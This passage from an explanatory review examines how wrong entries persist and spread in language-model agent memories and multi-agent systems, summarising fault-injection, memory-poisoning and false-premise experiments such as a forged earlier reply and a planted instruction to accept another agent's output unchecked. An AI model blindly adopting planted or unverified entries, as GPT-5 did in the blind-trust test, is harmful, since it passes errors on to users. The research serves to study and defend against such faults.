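| Memory | lost history; overly shortened context | a program deleted or compressed earlier messages |
| Action | wrong tool; wrong argument; malformed argument | GPT-5-mini or a program changed the tool call |
| Configuration | conflicting roles; blind trust in another agent | altered system prompts |
| Instructions | contradictory request; vague request | altered user prompts |
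| Communication | circular, duplicated or misdirected messages | a program changed the routing |

The faults were planted in three systems. MetaGPT wrote short programs, Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and Camel shopped in a simulated online store. Each ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3, both now more than a year old. The robustness score is the percentage of tasks a system still solved with a planted fault, out of those it had solved without one.

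Jia and colleagues based this score on a single normal run of each task, so some losses would have occurred without any fault. MetaGPT's filters removed every communication fault, yet its scores for those faults were above 93 percent instead of 100, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could explain. That variation could be much larger in Camel, which solved only 33 to 38 percent of its tasks even without a fault.

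The memory results come from the loss of a critical detail, which Jia and colleagues list as a planning fault in their methods but discuss as a memory fault in their results. Camel scored about 67 percent and MetaGPT more than 90. They attribute MetaGPT's higher score to its shared message pool, where later agents could find the missing detail. That is plausible, but the two systems were doing different work, and a programming task may be easier to reconstruct than a shopping request. A better test would run MetaGPT with and without its pool on the same programming tasks.

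The pool was much less effective against false information. In the fault Jia and colleagues call hallucination, GPT-5-mini replaced correct facts with plausible false ones, invented reasoning steps, or turned a cautious statement into a definite one. MetaGPT's score fell to 45.3 percent with GPT-5 and 23.3 percent with DeepSeek-V3. An agent may notice that a detail is missing and search for it, but a false detail leaves no gap, so the agent needs some other reason to look.

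When given impossible plans, Table-Critic scored above 89 percent, while MetaGPT scored 55.9 percent with GPT-5 and 43.8 percent with DeepSeek-V3. In Table-Critic, one agent judges the answer and sends it back for revision if it finds a mistake, whereas MetaGPT's agents work in a fixed sequence. The paper's claim that revision loops neutralize more than 40 percent of the faults that ruin linear systems appears to rest on this gap of about 45 points. The claim has the same weakness as the comparison of message pools, because questions about a table come with the table as evidence.

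### Were stronger models more robust?

In MetaGPT, GPT-5 recovered from false claims and impossible plans better than DeepSeek-V3 did, although it still lost more than half of the tasks in the hallucination test. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 comparing what it received with the original task, which was still available in the pool.

The order reversed when the fault was in an instruction. In the blind-trust test, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's output without checking it, then planted errors in that output. GPT-5 scored 6.3 percent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 percent. GPT-5 followed the instruction and approved the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher in Table-Critic when the researchers gave an agent conflicting roles, at 91.1 percent to GPT-5's 79.3 percent.

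More capable models therefore help when agents have both the evidence and permission to question an entry. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may be less likely to question an entry marked as not needing to be checked. These results cover only two models, so they don't establish a trend across model generations.

### When does a common store help?

A shared store exposes more agents to each error, but it also gives more agents a chance to check the error against evidence. Which effect is larger depends on how much less likely each reader becomes to adopt the error. If an entry goes from one reader to four, each must be less than a quarter as likely to adopt it for the error to spread less than before. Four readers of the same unsupported entry have no reason to be that much more careful. Adoption will fall that far only if the store also contains something that contradicts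 the entry and readers use it.

MetaGPT's results fit this account. The pool still contained the original request, which helped agents replace missing details and gave GPT-5 a reference for checking false claims. In the sales-report example, only the database schema could have served as such a reference.

More readers also make it more likely that somebody notices the error. If each of four agents independently has a 20 percent chance of spotting the wrong column name (another invented figure), there is a 59 percent chance that at least one does. In a common store, that agent could correct the entry for all of them. But agents that share a model and a store don't judge independently, so the real gain is probably smaller. The agent must also correct the entry before the others have built on it. The agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested worked around outdated paths but never edited the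 file.

Xie and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting an error and stopping it when they tested a defence against planted false claims. Their program split each message into separate claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and blocked any it classified as false. In its strictest setting, it kept the final result clean in 94 percent of runs. With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1 percent of final results were clean, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence.

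## How long does a wrong entry keep its influence?

An error that reaches only one agent can still do a lot of damage if that agent keeps relying on it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) followed two wrong claims through one run of a small model that rewrote its memory after every action. The memory placed the agent in a bathroom when it was in a kitchen, and described an empty metal pot as containing an unknown substance. When an observation contradicted both claims, the next version of the memory corrected the location but kept the unknown substance. The claim about the pot remained through several more observations of an empty pot, became vague, and then disappeared without ever being corrected. The location later became wrong again.

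This run shows that whether an error seems to be gone can depend on when someone checks. Choi and colleagues picked the run after the experiment, so it doesn't show how common such histories are.

### One error, four versions of a conversation

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured persistence under more controlled conditions. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each, where a turn is one question and one reply. At turn 3 they replaced the assistant's reply with one of two versions that differed only in whether a single statement was right or wrong.

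In an invented example, a user swims on Tuesdays, but the assistant's reply wrongly gives the day as Thursday. The error can continue in two ways. The program that updates the assistant's memory may record "swims on Thursdays", and the user may repeat the mistake by asking what to eat before Thursday's swim. To separate these effects, Xiao and colleagues chose independently which version of the reply the program and the user each received.

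| Reply given to the memory updater | Reply given to the simulated user | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Nowhere |
| Wrong | Correct | Memory only |
| Correct | Wrong | Next question only |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both |

Each version then continued separately for 12 more turns, with another language model playing the user. The effect of the error is the difference between a version with the error and the clean version.

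Xiao and colleagues looked for the error in four places. They checked whether the memory still contained it, whether an ordinary reply stated it or relied on it, and whether it came out when they asked directly ("On which day do I swim?"). They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the wrong and right answers, which can shift even while the model still gives the right one. This last measure is

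Y_P = log₂ P(wrong) / |wrong| − log₂ P(right) / |right|

where |wrong| and |right| are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. A positive value means that the model prefers the wrong answer, and an increase of one bit doubles that answer's relative probability per token.

The table shows the effect one turn after the error entered by both routes.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
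| Error in memory | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Error in the answer to a direct question | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Error in an ordinary reply | 0.584 | 0.642 |
| Shift towards the wrong answer, in bits per token | 2.726 | 1.646 |

After twelve turns, the effect on ordinary replies had fallen to 0.040 for Qwen and 0.067 for OLMo. Some of that fall must come from changes of subject, because a reply about holiday plans would not normally mention swimming. Direct questions, which avoid this problem, brought out the error for longer, so an assistant can stop mentioning an error that it would still repeat if asked. The error also stayed in memory for longer than it appeared in replies.

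Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the wrong reply had put the error into memory and the correct reply had not, which left 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. This selection guarantees the effect of 1.000 on memory at the first turn, so that figure is not a finding. All the later figures describe errors that were already in memory.

The memory route had more lasting effects than the question route. For the probability measure, this is partly due to the paper's formula, which gives the model the memory and the direct question but not the conversation. A misled user can therefore affect that measure only if a later update writes the mistake into memory. The simulated user also accepted the wrong reply, whereas a real user might have corrected it.

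The exact effect sizes depend on which model judges the replies. Qwen2.5-32B originally judged them. GLM-5.2, a newer model, agreed with it on 91.9 percent of 35,280 verdicts but found fewer errors overall. Under GLM-5.2's verdicts, the effects had the same direction and faded in much the same way.

### Does the memory lose the error, or lose everything?

In the main experiment, the model rewrote one running memory after every turn, and the error gradually faded from it. Xiao and colleagues also tested a store that kept each exchange as a separate record and retrieved the three that shared the most words with the current question. The error stayed in that store throughout, because nothing in its design removes records. Whether the record keeps causing harm depends on how often later questions retrieve it.

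The wrong entries may have faded through ordinary forgetting, because each rewrite was limited to 256 tokens and the model had to leave out more as the conversation grew. Xiao and colleagues don't report how long correct facts survived the same rewriting. Choi and colleagues warn that an update that discards history can remove errors but also lose facts the agent needs later. Repeated compaction lost Zahn and Chana's project rules in this way.

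In a store of separate records, an old record may still influence answers after a correction is added. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 74 questions for which the model's memory contained the current fact. The experimenters replaced an unrelated record with an older statement that contradicted that fact, and the prompt made clear which was newer. Correct answers fell from 74 to 33 for Qwen2.5 and from 74 to 65 for the newer Qwen3, and every answer that became wrong repeated the old fact.

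The drop may overstate the problem for ordinary corrections. In the paper's example, the old record names Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and the newer one names Thomas Kyd. Beaumarchais did write it, so the models' training also favoured the old record. Training would not favour an old record of the day somebody went swimming.

### Which errors last longest?

Xiao and colleagues divided their errors into constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile details and routines. With Qwen, wrong preferences kept their influence longest, mainly through the memory. With OLMo, wrong plans did, through both the memory and the user's later questions. Errors about constraints, decisions and profile details generally faded faster or varied more from turn to turn. The ranking is unreliable because each category began with only 24 conversations and the longest-lasting category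 differed between the two models. A wrong plan plausibly affects later questions more than a wrong preference does, since people ask about the next step of a plan.

An error also lasts longer when work has been built around it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous requests and cleared up the ambiguity in a later turn. In their opening example, an assistant polishes a memo it assumes is for a board meeting, then learns that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed launch. It adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone it used for the board.

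Lin and colleagues scored how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in the final output across 290 generated tasks. The score was 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding. They suggest that early assumptions in code become part of its interfaces and data structures, so a local edit doesn't remove them. Similarly, correcting the plan in the sales-report example wouldn't remove the wrong column name. The scores are rough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the outputs and was also one of the two models tested.

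### Repairing the memory, the conversation or both

In another experiment with Qwen and the rewritten memory, Xiao and colleagues made one repair before the third turn after the error. They then asked direct questions for the rest of the conversation and averaged the error's remaining effect.

| What they restored | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | |
| The dialogue | 0.129 | 27.5% |
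| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The last row is mostly a check on the method, because when the memory and the dialogue both match the clean version, only random variation in the user's questions can make the two conversations differ. The two middle rows are more informative. Restoring only the memory left about 30 percent of the effect, presumably because the wrong reply was still in the conversation, where the model could read it and the next memory update could record it again.

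Xiao and colleagues could restore a clean state because they had run a clean copy of the conversation in parallel. A real system has no such copy, so it must first find out which entry is wrong. It may also have to trace other entries built on that one.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, planted errors in an assistant's memory of text and images and tested whether correcting a single fact at the end of the dialogue would fix its answers. For comparison, they ran each conversation again with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. After the planted errors, 267 correct answers became wrong, but 55 of these were chance changes or also went wrong after the harmless edit. Putting the right fact back into the final memory fixed 209 of the other 212. The assistant answered from its memory instead of continuing a conversation, so no old dialogue could keep the error going.

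The timing of a correction also matters, though the error's age alone may not be the reason. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a generic correction restored the right answer at a rate of 0.42 when it came early, but only 0.04 after the model had kept relying on the error for eight turns. The rate for corrections directed at the error itself fell only from 0.79 to 0.50. When unrelated text separated the error from a generic correction, the success rate rose from 0.17 to 0.50. An error becomes harder to correct when the model keeps building on it, but weakens when the conversation moves on to something else, which fits the fading that Xiao and colleagues observed.

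Those figures come from a small model with the whole conversation in its context. In a later session, where only a compressed memory remained, corrections worked while the memory still contained the source material. Once the memory had dropped that material, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor the much stronger Grok 4.3 ever recovered the correct arithmetic answers, because an agent told that a total is wrong can't recalculate it without the original numbers.

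### Right once, then wrong again

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, tested whether models return to the truth after accepting a false premise. They contradicted each of ten well-established facts in five ways, from a forged earlier reply to an instruction to treat the falsehood as true. The false premise entered at turn 5 of a 15-turn session. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted it in 500 sessions, but the other two models often did.

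| Sessions | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the premise at least once | 264 of 500 | 182 of 500 |
| Later gave at least one answer without it | 195 | 172 |
| Then adopted it again | 166 | 140 |
| Recovered and had not relapsed by turn 15 | 29 | 32 |

GLM recovered in 94.5 percent of its 182 affected sessions, which is why Giovanny and colleagues call it "elastic", but only 32 of those sessions (18 percent) ended with a lasting recovery. In the median affected session, GLM adopted the premise in nine of the eleven turns from turn 5 onwards, and Gemini did so in ten. Many of the recoveries were therefore one or two correct answers among wrong ones.

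The relapse figures cover more than one behaviour. Sessions with the explicit instruction account for 60 of Gemini's 195 recoveries and 94 of GLM's 172. The instruction remained in the conversation, so a model that returned to the falsehood may have been obeying it. In the other sessions, the premise also remained in the conversation. The models read it again at every turn, but it affected only some answers.

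Models can also keep returning to a replaced instruction at a steady rate. *StateWise* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on dialogues in which a constraint changes partway through. The relapse rate was between 0.09 and 0.13 on every turn after the change and did not show the decline that Xiao and colleagues found. A model can also report the current constraint correctly and still follow the old one. Training taught the models to track the current constraints almost perfectly, but it roughly doubled relapses in Llama 3.1 8B.

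### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

A single correct answer is weak evidence that a wrong entry has no influence. Suppose the entry affects one answer in ten, about the rate in *StateWise*, and the answers are independent. A tester who asks ten questions will see no errors 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and needs to ask 29 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

A false premise can also move a model closer to the error without changing its answer. Probabilities aren't available for GPT-5.4 Mini, so Giovanny and colleagues examined the full GPT-5.4 in a shortened version of their test. When asked what quantity the kilogram measures, the model gave "mass" a probability of about 92 percent. That fell to about 56 percent when an instruction falsely stated that the answer was "weight". The model still answered "mass" because the test always took the most likely word. On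 the sum 1 + 1, the same kind of premise changed its answer from 2 to 1.

Asking the model directly is a better test than waiting for the error to appear, but a model can give the right answer and still act on the old fact. Qwen3.5-27B often did this in Chao and colleagues' tests. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a starker case, in which an agent's memory linked Tuesdays with doubling a total. The agent worked out that the correct answer to a new problem was 61, but still doubled it to 122.

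Deleting an entry can hide a fact without removing it. *MemCut* (2026) studied personal secrets rather than errors. After the message that disclosed a secret was deleted, the assistants' success at answering questions about it fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but tests could still recover the secret from the remaining records 85 to 99 percent of the time. Fewer other records will usually point to a false statement than to a true secret, unless the assistant has already written new entries based on the false statement.

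A convincing check would therefore include inspecting the store, asking the agents about the fact directly, and giving them a task whose result depends on it. The questions and the task would need to be repeated, since one success could be luck.

### Newer models and longer periods

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-version experiment with a leading 2026 model, and the two models that Xiao and colleagues used are small. Related tests suggest that stronger models resist some errors but not all. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed which commands worked while agents were using them, and counted calls to commands that no longer worked. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Some of these calls were unavoidable, because an agent that isn't told about a change can discover it only by trying the old command. When the test added other difficulties, Claude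 Sonnet 5's figure rose to 5.32.

A persistent memory reduced these calls from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent can use the memory to record a change, but the memory can also preserve the command that no longer works.

There is less evidence covering weeks or months. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that earlier memory benchmarks allowed updates over only two or three sessions. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a software project that one person ran with Claude Code for eight months. In the last two months, monitoring recorded 78,933 runs of the small programs that maintained the agent's memory, and 85 of them failed because of faults such as locked databases and unreadable characters. Helwig did not measure how many stored statements were false or how long they lasted, so a wrong note could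 have misled the agent for months without adding to the failure count.

The best figure in calendar time is still Ghimire and Damian's median of 59 days for unfixed lines in instruction files. It measures how long the lines stayed in the files, not how often agents acted on them.

Some errors could last indefinitely because they prevent the agent from finding evidence against them. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed" after a few timeouts and avoids that service in later sessions. The service may have recovered within minutes, but the agent never calls it again to find out. If the agent also bases new entries on the old one, the error can spread to them and to later entries based on them.

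## When does a self-written store correct itself, and when does it fill with errors?

An agent that answers questions from its own past entries and stores each new answer can multiply an error on its own. If it repeats a wrong entry, the store contains the error twice. If it answers correctly despite the wrong entry, the error becomes a smaller share of the store. A growing store can therefore get better or worse, depending on how often the agent repeats the errors it reads.

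### Agents repeat the cases they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on networked devices. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and their solutions to use as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

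The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the new solution resembled the old one. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they also found it in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Experience-following helps when the stored solution is right. To test the effect of wrong solutions, they compared the driving agent with an error-free version, which retrieved the same cases but saw the correct path in each instead of the agent's predicted path.

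The agent that saw its own paths did worse than the error-free version from the start. The gap widened when the agent stored every case or when a language model chose which cases to store. When it stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 drives the agent was slightly ahead. Perhaps a model can imitate its own good answers more easily than a recorded drive.

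The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Cases a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Cases that matched the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every case was never better than storing nothing. Storing only the cases a language model approved nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records but left the driving agent worse off than with its starting cases alone. A stricter filter compared each solution with the known right answer, as a stand-in for human review, which few deployed agents get on every task. In the driving test, the two filters let in almost the same number of cases (981 and 998 out of 2,000), so the 14-point difference between them came from which cases the agent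 kept.

Deletion depends on the same judgement. Xiong and colleagues deleted a case once the agent had retrieved it several times with poor results on average. When they judged results against the right answers, accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on hospital records, from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks, and by about one point in driving. When a language model judged the results, accuracy fell from 37.0 to 34.0 percent in driving and from 60.7 to 53.1 percent on network attacks, because this also deleted useful cases. Deleting cases that the agent rarely retrieved was safer, as it removed 60 to 85 percent of the store and changed accuracy by less than two points.

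### One question asked 150 times

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to one question about an invented company, because it is hard to follow a single error through thousands of different tasks. The true answer is a figure such as 68.91 million, and the false one differs from it in a single digit. The store starts with ten entries, of which one or nine are false. At each step the program picks eight entries at random, the agent answers the question, and the program adds the answer to the store. Nothing is deleted, so after 150 steps the store has 160 entries.

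Let n be the number of entries in the store and f the share of them that are false. The agent sees k entries, here eight, and φ is the share of those that are false. The copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the agent then gives a false answer. The average of γ(φ) over all the samples the store could produce is γ_eff(f).

The store contains nf false entries, and the next answer adds another with probability γ_eff(f). The expected share then becomes (nf + γ_eff(f)) / (n + 1), which is a change of (γ_eff(f) − f) / (n + 1). Chen and colleagues write this, in a slightly simplified form, as

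df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

where t counts the steps. The false share tends to rise when the agent answers falsely more often than the store does, and to fall when it answers falsely less often. An agent that simply repeated one of its eight entries at random would keep the share level on average, so an agent has to do better than that to clean its store.

If one of a store's n entries is false, f is 1/n. A random sample of k entries includes the false one with probability k/n, and the agent then repeats it with probability γ(1/k). The chance of a false answer is therefore (k/n) × γ(1/k), which exceeds 1/n when γ(1/k) is greater than 1/k. With eight entries in each sample, errors tend to multiply if the agent repeats a lone false entry in its sample more than 12.5 percent of the time. This assumes that the agent writes one entry per step, that the store deletes nothing, and that the agent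 makes no new mistakes.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, in 360 runs that began with one in ten entries false. In 353 of them, the threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false entries would rise or fall. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured copying in the same runs whose direction they predicted. Also, if most of the runs moved the same way, a rule that always guessed that direction would score well too.

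In a separate, more demanding test, the researchers measured the copy function on half of their invented companies and used it to predict what share of runs would end mostly false for the other half. The predictions were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. An earlier version of the copy function, measured on only three companies, was much less accurate. It predicted that 9 percent of runs with Gemma 3 27B would end mostly false, but 68 percent did.

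### Why the runs end at two extremes

If a store starts with nine false entries out of ten and the agent adds 150 answers, all false, the share of false entries rises to 159 out of 160, or 0.994. The share can't reach 1 because the original true entry is still there. If all 150 answers are correct, the share falls to 9 out of 160, or 0.056.

Most runs ended near one of these limits. Chen and colleagues ran five open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on 44 companies each, for a total of 220 runs. Every run started with nine in ten entries false. In 173 runs, more than half of the final store was false, with an average of 95 percent. In 39 runs, the false share fell to 31 percent or less, with an average of 16 percent. The other eight runs ended in between.

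On average, the stores ended up 79 percent false, but only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten points of that figure. It is more useful to know that about four runs in five ended almost entirely false.

The split arises because agents copy more readily when more of the entries they see are false. After a few false answers, the next sample is likely to contain more false entries, which makes another false answer more likely. When the researchers replaced the agent with a program that answered falsely 30 percent of the time regardless of what it read, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range that the real agents mostly avoided.

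Two runs with Gemma 3 27B started similarly but ended very differently. In both, the first sample contained seven false entries and one true one. In one run, the agent's first answer was the true figure, and the share of false entries fell to 32 percent by step 20 and 7 percent by the end. In the other, the agent first answered with the false figure and never wrote the true one in 150 steps. The two runs concerned different companies and figures, so luck in the first answer may not fully explain the difference. Across the 220 runs, the choice of company and figures explained 58 percent of the variation in the final share of false entries, while the choice of model explained 6 percent.

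The equation doesn't fully account for these results. For four of the five models, the measured copy function implied that a store starting at 90 percent false should get cleaner on average, yet most of those models' runs ended mostly false. Chen and colleagues also found that the direction after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of their first 15 runs, but could not explain why the outcome settled so early. Even when one model's store began with only one false entry in ten, half of its 20 runs ended mostly false.

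A store that has filled with errors still contains some true entries. If 90 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of eight includes at least one true entry 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Four models answering from such stores were right 13 to 23 percent of the time on a single try. With eight separate samples per question, at least one of the eight answers was right for 63 to 75 percent of the questions. The rewritten conversation memories in the previous section, by contrast, lost wrong entries over time but could lose correct ones too.

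### Larger models with the same evidence

Chen and colleagues predicted that fewer than half of the runs with leading commercial models would end mostly false. The actual figure was 85 percent, and it included all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that is now about a year old. (A summary figure in the paper gives 78.6 percent, which is the rate for the smaller open models.)

This is less surprising given that the agent sees seven or eight entries that agree on a figure for a company that doesn't exist, and perhaps one that disagrees. Even a more capable model has nothing else to go on, so the majority figure is the sensible answer. The result shows that capability can't replace missing evidence, but it is little evidence of how an agent would behave if it could look the figure up.

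Existing knowledge helped the models resist errors about real facts. When all eight entries named the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. For the invented companies, they repeated a false figure every time all the entries agreed on it. An agent's notes on a private project are closer to the invented companies, since the agent can't have learned the column names in a private database from its training.

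### Early corrections and false majorities

The researchers then tried four ways to keep the store from filling with errors. The most successful was to replace some of the agent's answers with true ones, as if someone had checked them against a reliable source. They compared making these replacements at the start, at even intervals, and at the end. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with mostly false entries in the store. Without any replacements, it was 47 percent.

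| True entries out of 150 | All at the start | Evenly spaced | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 |

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a store has ten entries and nine are false, adding fifteen true entries at the start lowers the false share to 9 out of 25, or 36 percent. If the agent has already added 135 false answers, adding the same fifteen leaves 144 out of 160 false, or 90 percent. Early entries also affect far more samples than late ones, because each entry affects every sample taken after it.

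Each figure in the table comes from only 15 runs, so one run changes it by almost seven points. The 47 percent without true entries is far below the 79 percent in the larger experiment. But the order was the same when Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 220 runs for each schedule. When someone can check only some of the entries in a growing store, the result supports checking the first ones, before the agent has built on them.

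A check based on agreement did harm when most of the store was already wrong. The researchers admitted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority. This check is a simplified relative of ConsistencyGate, which admits entries based on the model's agreement with itself. It was harmless or helpful when one entry in ten was false, but when nine in ten were false, it blocked corrections and admitted the error, and the stores of all five models ended up 99.3 percent false.

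Labels showing where each entry came from made a difference only when they correlated with whether the entry was true. The agent's own entries were about as reliable as those it had read, so knowing which entries it had written did little to help it decide which to believe. The fourth method, a separate slot containing the agent's previous answer, made no clear difference in stores that started mostly false, as one might expect, because the slot contained more of the agent's own output.

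### What changes when a search chooses the entries

All these results depend on choosing entries at random, but most real systems rank them by how well they match the question. Chen and colleagues tried a ranking based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. With this ranking, the share of runs that ended with mostly false entries fell from 53 to 3 percent when one entry in ten was false at the start, but rose from about 90 percent to 100 percent when nine in ten were.

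In a preliminary check, the ranking returned the same eight entries at all 59 consecutive steps, while a random choice never did. An agent that keeps reading the same old entries never sees its new answers, so mistakes in them can't affect later answers. The store then moves towards whichever answer was more common in those old entries. The search can't favour true entries, because the question doesn't contain the figure.

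This test covered at most three small models, with ten runs each, but the change is large enough that neither the 1/k threshold nor the proportion of runs that end mostly false should be applied to a system that retrieves entries differently. Real stores also contain many topics, and the questions put to them vary in wording, so the search would probably not return exactly the same entries every time.

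### Lessons that produce their own evidence

Agents also store general lessons drawn from their work. Suppose an agent doing chores in a simulated kitchen has stored the lesson to search the cabinets before looking for the microwave. It does this in its next ten tasks and still completes most of them. When it later looks through the records of those tasks for useful habits, it finds that the successful ones began with searching the cabinets, and it writes the lesson again. Deleting the original lesson wouldn't prevent this, because the records still show the behaviour it caused.

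Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores the record of each task and whether it succeeded, but no lessons. For a new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar records. It can use them as they are or write one of three kinds of temporary advice from them: actions that worked, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. It discards the advice after the task. The program chooses among these four options based on which ones worked on similar past tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call needed to write advice.

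The researchers gave each memory design ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then tested it on new tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld has simple science experiments. Reflexion is an older method in which the agent keeps written reflections on its attempts. The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved.

| Model and tasks | Stored records | Stored lessons | Both stored | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
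|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
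| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine rows. With Gemma, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld, and storing both records and lessons did better on ScienceWorld. Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9 percent, compared with 53.5 for stored records alone and 49.0 for stored lessons alone. It averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for the design that stored only records, so writing fresh advice each time did not increase the number of calls overall.

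Part of Anti-Persistence's advantage may come from how it chooses among its four options, which the other designs lack. A closer comparison changed only whether the system stored the advice afterwards. With Llama-4-Scout, storing the advice lowered the success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the drops were smaller, from 96.0 to 92.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 54.0 to 47.3 percent on WebShop.

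These drops show that the stored lessons did harm, but an agent can fail because of a bad lesson without writing it again. To look for regeneration, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. They then traced each new lesson back to the lessons the agent was using when it produced the source records. In most of the six settings, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than those without one, by as much as 55 percentage points.

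Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this association doesn't establish a cause. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because the agent would retrieve certain lessons mainly on those tasks, fail often, and draw further lessons from the failures. The flags also don't show that the old and new lessons contain the same mistake. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of lessons in each group or a way to estimate the uncertainty. Researchers could plant a known wrong lesson, delete it after several tasks, and check whether the agent writes it again from the records.

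Anti-Persistence might not stop that. Temporary advice can still affect the agent's actions, and the records of those actions remain in the store. Its main protection is that the simulated environment supplies the task's real outcome for each record, much as the stricter filter on the driving agent relied on known correct paths. An unnecessary search of the cabinets could pass even this test, because the task still succeeds.

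Discarding every lesson also loses the benefit of correct ones. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23 percent without any lessons, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with wrong ones. Keeping only lessons that pass a review had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted new lessons before storage, success on WebShop rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent for an agent that relied on stored lessons. Adding the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Wang and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, but the 12-point drop suggests that a lesson can pass review and still be worse than advice written for the task at hand.

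## What happens when a consumer assistant remembers something wrong about its user?

A consumer assistant with a memory also writes its own entries, but most of them are about its user, who knows better than any reviewer whether they are true. That knowledge helps only if the user can see a wrong entry, connect it with the odd answer it caused, and permanently delete it.

### What ChatGPT keeps and what a user can delete

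ChatGPT uses past conversations in two main ways. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. A second setting lets ChatGPT use information from past chats that the user never asked it to save. In OpenAI's example, if a user once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT may take this into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. Users can turn on saved memories alone, both settings, or neither.

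ChatGPT also has a memory summary. According to AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a software vendor's guide based on OpenAI's help pages, users can read the summary, correct it, mark a subject with "Don't mention this again", and check the sources listed under a personalized reply. Not every plan or region has all of these controls. The summary also may not include everything ChatGPT's memory can draw on, so a user might read all of it, find no mistake, and still get answers based on a wrong inference.

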